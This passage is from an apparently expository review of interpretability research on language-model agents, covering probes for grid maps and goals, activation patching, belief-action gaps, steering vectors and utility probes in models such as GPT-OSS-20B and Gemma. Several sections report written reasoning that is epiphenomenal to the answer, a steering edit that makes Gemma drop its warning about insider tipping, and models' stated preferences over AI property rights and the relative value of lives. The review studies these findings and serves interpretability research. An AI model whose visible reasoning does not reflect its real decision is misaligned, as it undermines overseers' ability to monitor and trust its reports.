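| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 45% | 52% |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 42% | 37% |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 40% | 20% |

The paper gives 75.7 per cent for the nonlinear probe on 11 by 11 grids and 39.1 per cent for the linear probe "in the same setting", but the poster gives the 39.1 per cent figure for the largest grids. The last two columns are based on the cell to which the nonlinear probe assigns the highest probability of holding the agent or the goal. This is often the wrong cell, but on average it is less than two cells from the correct one, even on the largest grids.

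The decoded maps are blurred. On 15 by 15 grids, the probe labels the real goal cell correctly 87 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the cells it labels "goal" are the goal, so it marks about a dozen goal cells per map. Some of the blur probably comes from the probe's training. Arghal and colleagues repeated the rarer examples until every label was equally common, which encourages a probe to use "agent" and "goal" too often.

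### Is the map really nonlinear?

Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly, but their linear probe would have failed even if the encoding were simple.

Suppose that one of the activations of the target robot in the corridor exactly equals its position, *p*. A linear probe deciding whether the robot is in cell *x* can only compute a score of the form *ap* + *bx* + *c*. The score should be high when *p* and *x* are both 2 or both 8, and low when one is 2 and the other is 8. But the two high scores add up to 10*a* + 10*b* + 2*c*, and so do the two low scores, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* can work. The grid probe has the same problem, because it receives the cell's coordinates as inputs alongside the activations. A nonlinear probe can compare *p* with *x* and answer correctly.

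Fitting a separate linear readout for each cell avoids this. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted such readouts to GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models. Their agents move through 5 by 5 grids and see only the four neighbouring cells, while the prompt lists everything seen so far. The readouts labelled about 96 to 98 per cent of cells correctly as free, blocked or not yet seen, compared with about 61 per cent for always choosing the most common label for each position. For GPT-OSS-20B, they labelled all 25 cells correctly in 72 per cent of cases.

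These grids are smaller, and the prompt lists the coordinates of each known cell, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. But the scores on the smaller grids leave little reason to think that GPT-OSS-20B can only encode a map nonlinearly. They also suggest that the blur in the larger maps may depend on grid size, prompt format and probe design.

The decoded map gets worse after the model has reasoned. On 11 by 11 grids, its accuracy falls from 75 to 60 per cent, and the share of goal cells that the probe labels correctly falls from 83 to 56 per cent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in how precisely probes can locate the same model on its grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model's activations shift from representing the surroundings to selecting the next move. The model can still use the grid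 in the prompt and its own written reasoning, so a worse decoded map does not mean that it has lost access to the layout.

Probes for the distance to the goal were not clearly less accurate after reasoning. A nonlinear probe's average error improved from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 after it, but the share of the variation it explained fell slightly, from 40 to 36 per cent.

### Mistaken beliefs or missing goals?

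With a decoded map, researchers can judge an agent's moves by what it seems to believe. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map, the agent may have the intended goal but a mistaken belief, like the corridor robot with the faulty position sensor.

For each move, Arghal and colleagues decoded the agent's map of the grid from its activations before reasoning, placed the agent and the goal in their most likely cells, and calculated which moves would be optimal if that map were correct. On average, 82.5 per cent of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid. They conclude that many of the agent's apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

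The agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map, with an average of about 87 per cent optimal on the real grid. This weakens the explanation above, which depends on the agent acting on the decoded map. An appendix to the paper also reports how often a move that was wrong on the decoded map was right on the real grid, which is the reverse of the main test. Together, the percentages imply roughly the following split for every 100 moves.

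| Move is optimal on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89 | 66 |
| The real grid only | 9 | 13 |
| The decoded map only | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 8 |

On the smallest grids, moves that fit only the real grid are several times more common than moves that fit only the decoded map, so most differences between the two maps are probably the probe's errors rather than the agent's. On the largest grids, the two kinds of move are equally common. The decoded map may therefore capture some of the agent's misperceptions, but the real grid explains its moves just as well.

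Chance could also account for some of the 57.9 per cent. In an open room, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move is often optimal on an inaccurate map. In a maze, usually only one move is optimal. The decoded map explained 88.4 per cent of wrong moves on grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in full mazes, which is the pattern that chance would produce. Arghal and colleagues do not report a comparison with maps that are wrong at random, such as the real grid with the agent and the goal shifted by a cell or two. If the decoded maps explained many more wrong moves than the shifted ones, there would be a much stronger case that mistaken beliefs led to those moves.

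To allow for the blur in the maps, they considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely cells for the agent and the goal. The maps then explained more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But if a move counts as optimal when it is optimal for any of the candidates, adding candidates can only raise the share of moves explained.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest a different kind of failure, in which an agent chooses a wrong move even though its activations contain the information needed for a better one. Working with small grids, they fitted linear readouts to estimate how far each possible move would leave the agent from its goal, given the obstacles it knew about. GPT-OSS-20B chose a wrong move in about 38 per cent of states, and in almost all of these the readout ranked a best move first. Across the three models, the readout was right and the move was wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of states.

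Both accounts could be true, since a large maze may be harder to encode than a 5 by 5 grid. But neither probe directly measures what the agent believes or acts on. Researchers train these probes to predict the true state of the world, so the results show how much accurate information is available in the activations. In preliminary tests, patching activations changed the agent's move only when Arghal and colleagues replaced them in every layer at once.

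### Decoding the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the agent's future moves from its activations. Their decoder takes the activations of three tokens and predicts the next ten moves all at once. If it predicted them one after another, it could use its first prediction to predict the rest, for example by continuing in a straight line. The result might then look like a plan even if the activations encoded only the next move.

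The decoder was trained on 3,000 runs and scored by how often its first *N* moves were all correct. For the next move alone, the best decoder was right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.49 per cent using those from afterwards. The activations from after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning were better for longer ones. With these earlier activations, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of runs and the first seven in 3.8 per cent. Random guessing would get five right in about 0.1 per cent.

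Random guessing is a weak baseline, because an agent on its way to a goal often continues in the same direction and rarely turns back. Filling the slots all at once does not fully solve this problem. Each slot is predicted from the same activations, so the decoder can infer the likely first move and repeat it in later slots. The decoder might also infer part of the route from positions alone. If the activations encode roughly where the agent and the goal are, it could learn that an agent to the upper left of its goal tends to go down and right.

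To test whether the decoder was solving the maze itself, Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers. If it was, larger decoders should do better, but the two-layer decoder did best overall. This is some evidence that the decoder was not solving the maze, although a larger decoder may also do worse because 3,000 runs are too few to train it well.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, play games in which each player has to infer something hidden. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier choices. Linear probes on the models' activations could estimate the opponent's strategy and the game's Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by changing alone. The same kind of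 probe trained on the numbers in the prompt did nearly as well on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past choices, but stayed near chance on the equilibrium. The models' activations therefore contained the result of a calculation that the probe could not have done by itself.

A similar check for the grid world would be to give the decoder the true positions of the agent, goal and walls instead of the activations. If it then predicted the agent's moves just as well, there would be no reason to think the activations contained a plan in addition to a map. Hanna and Ameisen make the related criticism that most researchers studying planning in language models look for signs of a goal and not for reasoning about how to reach it.

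Coding agents provide a more realistic test of whether activations can be used to predict the future. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs in which two medium-sized models worked on real software problems by reading files, editing code and running tests. They trained linear probes to predict whether the current version of the program would pass its tests. Given one passing and one failing version, the best probe ranked the passing one higher 83 per cent of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Other probes predicted the program's state better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, before the agent had made the intervening edits.

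Silva and colleagues call this the agent's "latent programming horizon". But a program's test results stay the same until the next edit, and the typical run contained only two edits in 52 steps. A probe that reads the state of the current program will therefore often be right about the program 25 steps later. The activations may also encode how hard the problem is, and agents are more likely to solve easy problems at any stage. Shuffling the labels does not rule out either explanation. Better evidence of foresight would come from comparing cases in which a later edit makes a failing program pass with equally hard problems that the agent never solves.

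### Does a map with a goal on it represent the goal?

In the decoded maps, "goal" is a label for a cell, just like "wall". The model would probably encode the position of the letter G even if the prompt asked it only to describe the grid. Finding G in the activations therefore shows that the model has information about where its goal is, but not that anything marks that cell as the place to reach. A reader raised the same question about the maze network, asking whether its cheese channels held a motivation or only a belief about where the cheese was.

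Arghal and colleagues propose moving the goal to see whether the encoded distance to it changes too. They would take such a change as evidence that the agent tracks its position relative to the goal. But moving the goal, marked G, also changes the grid, so a model that only encoded what is on the grid might pass this test. Changing the instruction while keeping the grid the same would be more informative. If the prompt told the agent to walk to a different letter or to stay away from G, the encoded map should stay the same, but any representation of the goal as something to reach should change.

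The distance from each cell to the goal is closer to what an agent needs to choose its moves. Luo and colleagues could read this distance for every cell in the 5 by 5 grid from the activations of a single token. Their readout also worked for cells from which a known obstacle forces a detour, and it was much more accurate there than counting steps as if the grid had no walls. The decoded distances resemble the value robot's table.

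Testing whether distances to other cells can also be read from the activations would help to interpret this result. If the distance to an arbitrary corner were just as easy to read, the activations might contain general knowledge of the grid, with no special role for the goal. If only the distance to the goal were readable, that would suggest the model organises its knowledge of the grid around the goal.

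The grids with a locked door allow another test, because the agent must reach the key, then the door, then the goal. Arghal and colleagues have released the activations from these runs, so other researchers could check whether the encoded distances switch from one object to the next at the right moments.

### Would other agents encode the same things?

Luo and colleagues' results for the two Qwen2.5 models suggest that maps can be decoded from models other than GPT-OSS-20B. It is less clear whether a model builds the same map when the task is presented differently, because rotating or reflecting a grid changes its layout but not how the prompt presents it.

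In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same mazes in two formats, a list of connected cells and a grid of symbols. When told to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86 per cent of 5 by 5 mazes presented as lists and 34 per cent of those presented as grids. Google has since released much stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence of what its current models can do. Li and colleagues conclude that the models they tested lack robust spatial models of the world. But their evidence is behavioural, and a model could also fail because it misreads one of the formats before it tries to build a map.

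*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) examines language models' activations for signs of a spatial map shared across tasks. Probes could partly decode spatial information from the middle layers, but this information was short-lived, and tasks about relations, orientation and coordinates relied on mostly different features. An agent may therefore encode its surroundings differently when it reads a grid than when it follows directions, so a probe trained on the first task could miss what the agent encodes in the second.

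Probes can transfer between more similar tasks. Silva and colleagues trained probes on one collection of software problems and found that they also worked on another without retraining. In both collections, the agent has to repair or extend programs until they pass their tests, so its goal is much the same.

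## Does that encoded information control the agent's actions?

Probes can read a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, but the model might not use that map to choose its moves. To test this, Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching on pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where no move was optimal on both grids and the model chose an optimal move on each. If the model uses its representation of the grid to choose moves, copying that representation from one grid into its run on the other should change the move.

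The researchers copied activations from one grid to another at four sites: the tokens of the whole grid, the tokens of the changed cells, the last tokens before the model's reasoning, and the last tokens after it. At each site they patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately, and none of these 456 patches changed the move. Patching every layer at once changed the move only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. The move stayed the same in 144 control patches between grids with the same best move.

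Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information behind the move is distributed across layers. The all-layer patches are weak evidence for this, because they were more or less guaranteed to succeed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if every effect of the input passes through a set of activations, copying the whole set from another run reproduces that run's output exactly. The last layer's activations at the token before the action are such a set, since only a fixed final step separates them from the output. The activations at the grid's tokens across all layers are another, as long as the rest of the text is the same, so patching them all amounts to showing the model the other grid.

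The failures are more informative. In this kind of network, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so replacing the whole grid's activations at layer 7 also changes everything later layers compute at those tokens. Information about the old grid then survives only in later tokens, yet the move never changed. Either what those tokens had copied from the grid in the first few layers was enough to determine the move, or the model had some other record of the old grid, such as reasoning it had already written. Patching groups of early layers together would help distinguish these explanations.

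### The belief–action gap

Okcu and colleagues, a team overlapping with the first, followed up by asking how well the same model's moves fit what it seems to believe and prefer. They used a single 9 by 9 grid where the agent must collect a key and open a door to reach the goal. The grid has 39 open cells and, counting the key and the door, 142 possible states. The data come from 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

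For each decision, probes on the model's activations estimate the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together these estimates give a probability for every state, which serves as the agent's decoded belief. Okcu and colleagues then use the agent's moves to infer how much it values each state. They assume that a move is more likely if it leads to a higher-value state, and they calculate each state's value as a weighted sum of the activations recorded there.

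The belief–action gap is the expected value the agent gives up by not making the best move according to its decoded belief:

*R* = max over *b* of E[*g*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, *b* ranges over all four moves, and *g*(*s*, *b*) is the value of the state the agent reaches by making move *b* in state *s*. E is the average over the possible states, weighted by the decoded belief.

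Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.7 that the agent is in cell A and 0.3 that it is in cell B, and that only two moves are worth considering.

| | Value after moving up | Value after moving right |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent is in A (0.7) | 4 | 1 |
| If the agent is in B (0.3) | 0 | 5 |
| Expected value | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Moving up has an expected value of 2.8, compared with 2.2 for moving right, so the gap is 0.6 if the agent moves right and zero if it moves up. An agent that could learn its position before moving would get 4 in cell A and 5 in cell B, or 4.3 on average. That is 1.5 more than the expected value of moving up, and this difference is the value of perfect information. Adding it to the gap gives the total expected regret, which is 2.1 for the agent that moves right.

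Okcu and colleagues compared the move the model makes after reasoning with the move it makes when forced to answer straight away.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief–action gap, states the probes had not seen | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information, all decisions | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy), all decisions | 1.494 | 2.085 |
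| Agent's exact cell decoded, unseen states | 34.8% | 13.1% |

After reasoning, the model's moves are more consistent with its decoded belief about the grid, although that belief is less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the greater consistency does not come simply from a more precise belief.

The gap may have fallen partly because the agent's belief became less certain, even where its moves stayed the same. In the example, an agent that is certain it is in cell A and still moves right has a gap of 3. If its certainty drops to 0.7, the gap for the same move drops to 0.6, because the two moves now look more alike. Total regret fell much less than the gap did, from 0.681 to 0.582 over all decisions and from 0.700 to 0.670 on unseen states. Since the true state of the grid is always known, calculating the regret in the true state both times could remove the effect of the less certain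 belief.

The inferred values are also unreliable. On states left out of the fitting, they predict 45.2 per cent of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2 per cent before it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. When the agent seems to act against its values, the estimate of those values may therefore be wrong. The smaller gap after reasoning may also partly reflect a better fit, because the researchers fitted the two sets of values separately.

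The activations can be used to predict the optimal move much more accurately than the move the agent will make. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the optimal moves instead of the agent's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent.

Asking the model about the grid gives a similar result. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked. The researchers picked these cases from a small set of failures, so they don't show how common this is. The model also answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out something it hadn't considered when it moved.

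### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues tracked how 1,276 decisions formed by interrupting the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and making it choose a move each time. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

Commitment here means the point after which the model's preferred move no longer changes. The median decision reached it 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. It came earlier when the reasoning was short (32 per cent of the way through in the shortest quarter of cases) than when it was long (60 per cent in the longest quarter). In the 753 decisions where the final choice appeared clearly in the reasoning text, the preference had nearly always settled before that, typically 523 tokens earlier.

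These changes of preference rarely come from corrected beliefs. At intermediate points in 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions about its current state, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings, the key and the door, so they could have missed a change in the model's beliefs about a more distant part of the route.

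The same model settles at a similar stage on other tasks. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off its reasoning after each sentence on problems in mathematics, logic and science. The model's confidence in its final answer jumped most between 43 and 68 per cent of the way through its reasoning, depending on the set of problems. On one set of mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next. In the grid world, by contrast, the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. This difference may arise partly because Scalena and colleagues kept only problems where reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence, whereas Okcu and colleagues included every decision.

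Scalena and colleagues describe the reasoning after this point as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. When they tested this by changing 20 per cent of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs. When they kept only the text up to the jump and changed 20 per cent of the numbers there, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent. But changing half of the numbers after the jump altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text can still affect the answer.

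A model whose preference has settled may not have stored a decision. Forcing an answer shows what the model would choose if it stopped at that point, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model marks the choice as final. Probes can mislead in a related way. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes on a puzzle in which the model considers several candidates. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time. A similar probe identified the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to identify. A probe that predicts the grid agent's next move from the tokens just before it may likewise be detecting a word the model is about to write.

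### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues next tried to change the agent's choice. In one experiment, they took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the model's reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the added reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move for the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. The added text had a strong effect even when it was only the first tenth of the other decision's reasoning.

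Adding a single sentence could also change the model's move. The sentence said that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's second choice. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given the move it eventually made without the added sentence a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 per cent of the time.

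Editing activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with a steering vector for the intended move worked no better than using a random vector of the same size.

| Change | Preferred move becomes the intended one |
|---|---|
| Most of the reasoning from another decision | 68.9% |
| One sentence recommending the second choice | 62.5% to 100% |
| Steering vector | 3.6% |
| Random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
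| Replacing a small part of the 12-token state | 0% |
| Replacing the whole 12-token state in one layer | 20.8% |

Replacing the whole state changed the preferred move in 25.0 per cent of pairs, and in most of these the new move was the intended one. If the replacement had only disrupted the agent, the changes would have been spread over three possible moves, so the 12 tokens seem to carry some information about which move to make. The rates of any change and of the intended change equal 6 and 5 out of 24, so the sample may have been small.

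The table overstates the difference between text and activations as ways to control the model. New text changes the activations at every layer for every token it contains, so it is also a very large edit to the activations. When researchers edit the activations of 12 tokens in one layer, the earlier reasoning stays in place and still supports the original move. The median decision has 1,480 tokens of reasoning, and the model can attend to all of them when it answers.

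### Why the activation edits had so little effect

One possible explanation is redundancy, as in the maze-solving network, where editing all 11 cheese channels worked better than editing one. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a small example from a language model, GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. The model was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts after the removal of 15 features that each responded to a particular name. If redundancy explains the results in the grid world, editing more layers and tokens should steadily increase the effect. Arghal and colleagues tested only single layers and all layers at once, so their results do not show whether it does.

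Information may instead reach the action mainly through the written reasoning. The model could read the grid, write down where things are, and choose its move from what it has written. This fits the strong effect of transplanted text. Before commitment, 68 per cent of the sentences in the agent's reasoning describe the grid, compared with 29 per cent afterwards.

Text matters less for some tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the probes' accuracy rose more gradually as the models reasoned. Finding a route through a grid is probably more like the hard science questions, because it takes several steps.

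Activations can also control an agent's choice before it has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. Probes could predict the decision from the models' activations before the first word of reasoning. The researchers made a steering vector from those activations and applied it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the highest strengths they tried, the vector reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions when the models reasoned, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

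The model's written reasoning often changed to fit the edit to its activations. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unedited model explained that it could not play music, while the edited model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. This suggests that activations can shape the written reasoning, which then leads to the action. The reasoning may therefore be an important step towards the action, but not where the decision begins.

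*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) provides evidence that encoded information controls an agent's actions. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single verb, where one version leads the model to call a tool and the other to answer in text. In Qwen3-8B, patching traced this difference in behaviour to the last position of the prompt, and one vector controlled the choice across prompts.

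Calling a tool may be easier to control than moving in a grid. The agent either calls a tool or doesn't, and a general readiness to use tools could shift that decision the same way across many prompts. The right direction to move depends on where the agent, the walls and the goal are. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some of its components, so steering it would need a different technique.

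A third possibility is that Okcu and colleagues edited the wrong place. They chose the 12-token window because they could decode the model's decisiveness there (how strongly it favoured one move over the others). A model can be equally decisive about going up and going down, so activations that encode decisiveness don't necessarily encode the choice of move, let alone the goal. Even decisiveness was only somewhat easier to predict from the activations (a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values) than from the length of the reasoning (0.64). The steering vector may also have been poor. In another small grid world, an ordinary steering vector failed at a fork in the route where a vector based on gradients succeeded.

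Finally, the model may not use the decoded information at all. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports something close to this in a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Probes could decode many facts about each puzzle, but removing the directions the probes used had weak effects or did no more harm than removing random directions. Editing the network's whole state had much larger effects.

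The map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B just before it reasons could be a by-product of this kind. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model does not need a blurred map of it. The map might help the model begin its reasoning, or training to predict text might have produced the map for some other purpose. But the model must use the grid in some form, because its moves change when the grid does.

The available results do not rule out any of these explanations, and more than one may be true. Researchers could test them by editing the encoded position of the goal before the model reasons and then letting it write freely. If the model uses that information and passes it on through text, its reasoning should describe the goal in the new position. If the information is a by-product, both the reasoning and the move should stay the same. If the model stores the information redundantly, only larger edits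 should work.

### What a convincing test needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even an intervention supports only the claim that changing some activations changes the behaviour on average. It takes stronger evidence to support a claim about a single case, such as that the agent would not have walked into a certain wall if a particular activation had been different. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

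Researchers can overinterpret an intervention even when it works. Joshi and colleagues point out that a steering vector can control behaviour but may mix several concepts. Patching can show that a set of activations is sufficient to change an action without showing that it is necessary, since other pathways in the model may have the same effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, ask researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions.

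A random vector is often too weak a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint naming a wrong answer, then asked them to explain their answers. The experiments tested whether the explanation draws on the model's representation of the hint. In the most promising case, a direction that encoded the hint had a clearly larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the hint, produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so most of the apparent success came from the fitting procedure. Eftekharizadeh also recommends choosing where to intervene before seeing any results of the intervention, and checking that the real and control edits are equally large.

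Learned edits need a further check, because training an edit to change the output may create an effect that the network would not produce on its own. In one film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying a single learned direction changed the model's answer about three times as much as copying the entire state that contained it. This can happen when the rest of the state would have counteracted the change. Changing only the training objective removed most of these excess effects. They propose comparing learned edits with copying the whole state, which involves no learning.

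When an intervention fails, researchers need evidence that it could have worked. Han and colleagues planted an artificial signal for the final answer in the activations and confirmed that their probe could detect it at a tenth of full strength. But their steering experiment did not pass its checks, so they drew no conclusion from it. Okcu and colleagues had no steering vector already known to work on GPT-OSS-20B, and accept that their failures do not show that the information is unused. Eftekharizadeh would describe such a result as "not established" for the route tested.

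A useful first check is how well a simple predictor does when given only the prompt. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used probes to predict whether an agent would ask its user a question or act immediately. The probes scored close to 1.0, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a predictor that used only the prompt's words and a few facts about its contents scored 0.93 to 0.99 on one family of models. The probes added little in that case, and the paper relies on its interventions instead.

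For the grid agent, a convincing test would change only the encoded position of the goal. Because the layout is known, researchers could predict the agent's new move from each starting cell. They would choose where to make the edit using one set of grids, test it on another, and compare it with an equally large edit fitted to shuffled goal positions. If the encoded position controls the agent's actions, the edited agent should take a sensible route to the new position and still avoid walls. Erasing the position should stop the agent from heading for the goal but leave its knowledge of the walls intact. To test whether the edit acts through the agent's written reasoning, researchers could repeat it while holding the text fixed.

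## Do language models contain internal measures of value that drive their choices?

The value robot in the corridor reaches the charger by following its table of values, without a stored target. A language model might similarly rank its options on an internal scale without anything that marks an outcome as its goal. Okcu and colleagues inferred values of this kind from the grid agent's moves, but those values predicted fewer than half of its moves in new states. Results are clearer when researchers describe two options in words and ask a model to choose.

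### Do a model's choices fit a single scale?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because models often favour the first option.

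They then looked for a set of utilities, one per outcome, that would explain the answers. Since a model doesn't always answer the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84 per cent of the time.

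Such a scale can fit a model's preferences only if they are fairly consistent. A model that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* has no consistent ranking of the three. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. Utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processed a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes' predictions explained the models' choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This shows that the utilities can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses them to choose. A model could also give consistent answers because it had learned which outcomes people generally like, and a probe could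 decode that knowledge from its activations.

Later work has questioned how far the consistency extends. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) contrasts that consistency with a 2025 finding by Mikaelson and colleagues that models have graded but often incoherent preferences about outcomes specific to AI. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Khan and colleagues that the format of the questions strongly affects the preferences researchers measure.

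The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates between lives, and these could depend heavily on format. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this from utility curves of the form *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. If a model's answers hardly depend on the number, *a* is small, and even a slight preference for one country implies an enormous exchange rate.

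### A direction that changes choices

Gilg and colleagues asked models to choose between tasks rather than hypothetical outcomes, and then to do the task they chose. They drew 6,000 tasks from five collections that included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices of Gemma-3-27B and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, they calculated a utility for each task, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done.

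A linear probe then learned to predict each task's utility from the activations *x* at the token that closes the user's message:

predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

The weights *w* define a direction in the network's activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On tasks from a topic missing from the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes each task's text did worse, so the preference vector captures more than the subject matter.

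Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's choices between pairs of tasks by adding the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. At the highest strength, the edit was 6 per cent of the typical size of the activations. Across 150 pairs, the probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 when they steered against it to about 0.99 when they steered towards it. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing results from the same pairs, so the exact end points are exploratory, but the effect is far too large to be an artefact of how they chose the range.

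The steering vector for the grid agent's moves did no better than a random one. One difference is that in both tasks the prompt describes each option in words, and researchers can attach value to those words. A move in a maze has no such description, and how good it is depends on where everything else is.

Another of Gilg and colleagues' experiments suggests that the vector does more than make a task more noticeable, which might by itself lead the model to choose it. Gemma read a long business request that contained an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Positive steering on the problem passage suppressed the warning that Gemma would otherwise have given, whereas making the passage more noticeable should have made a warning more likely. In a harmless version of the request, negative steering on the matching passage made Gemma invent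 a problem 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for steering on a neutral passage elsewhere.

Gemma's choices depend on more than the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations at every token, the model made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread over many other directions, which would explain why strongly adding the vector can change a choice but removing it rarely does.

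They also traced when the choice forms. Steering on the tasks' own tokens worked in layers 17 to 26. They also copied the activations of the message's closing token from a run with the tasks in the opposite order. This flipped more than half of the choices in layers 28 to 34, and almost none from layer 35 onwards. The pattern is consistent with the model evaluating each task as it reads, then collecting the result at the end of the message. In a follow-up test, the copied activations flipped about 84 per cent of choices when the two prompts contained the same tasks, and about 31 per cent when the second prompt contained unrelated ones. The closing token therefore seems to hold both which task was chosen and its place in the list.

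The result may not extend to other models. The probe for Qwen-3.5-122B was slightly more accurate than Gemma's, but steering with it moved the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Like GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen may need a steering method designed for its type of network.

### Whose values are they?

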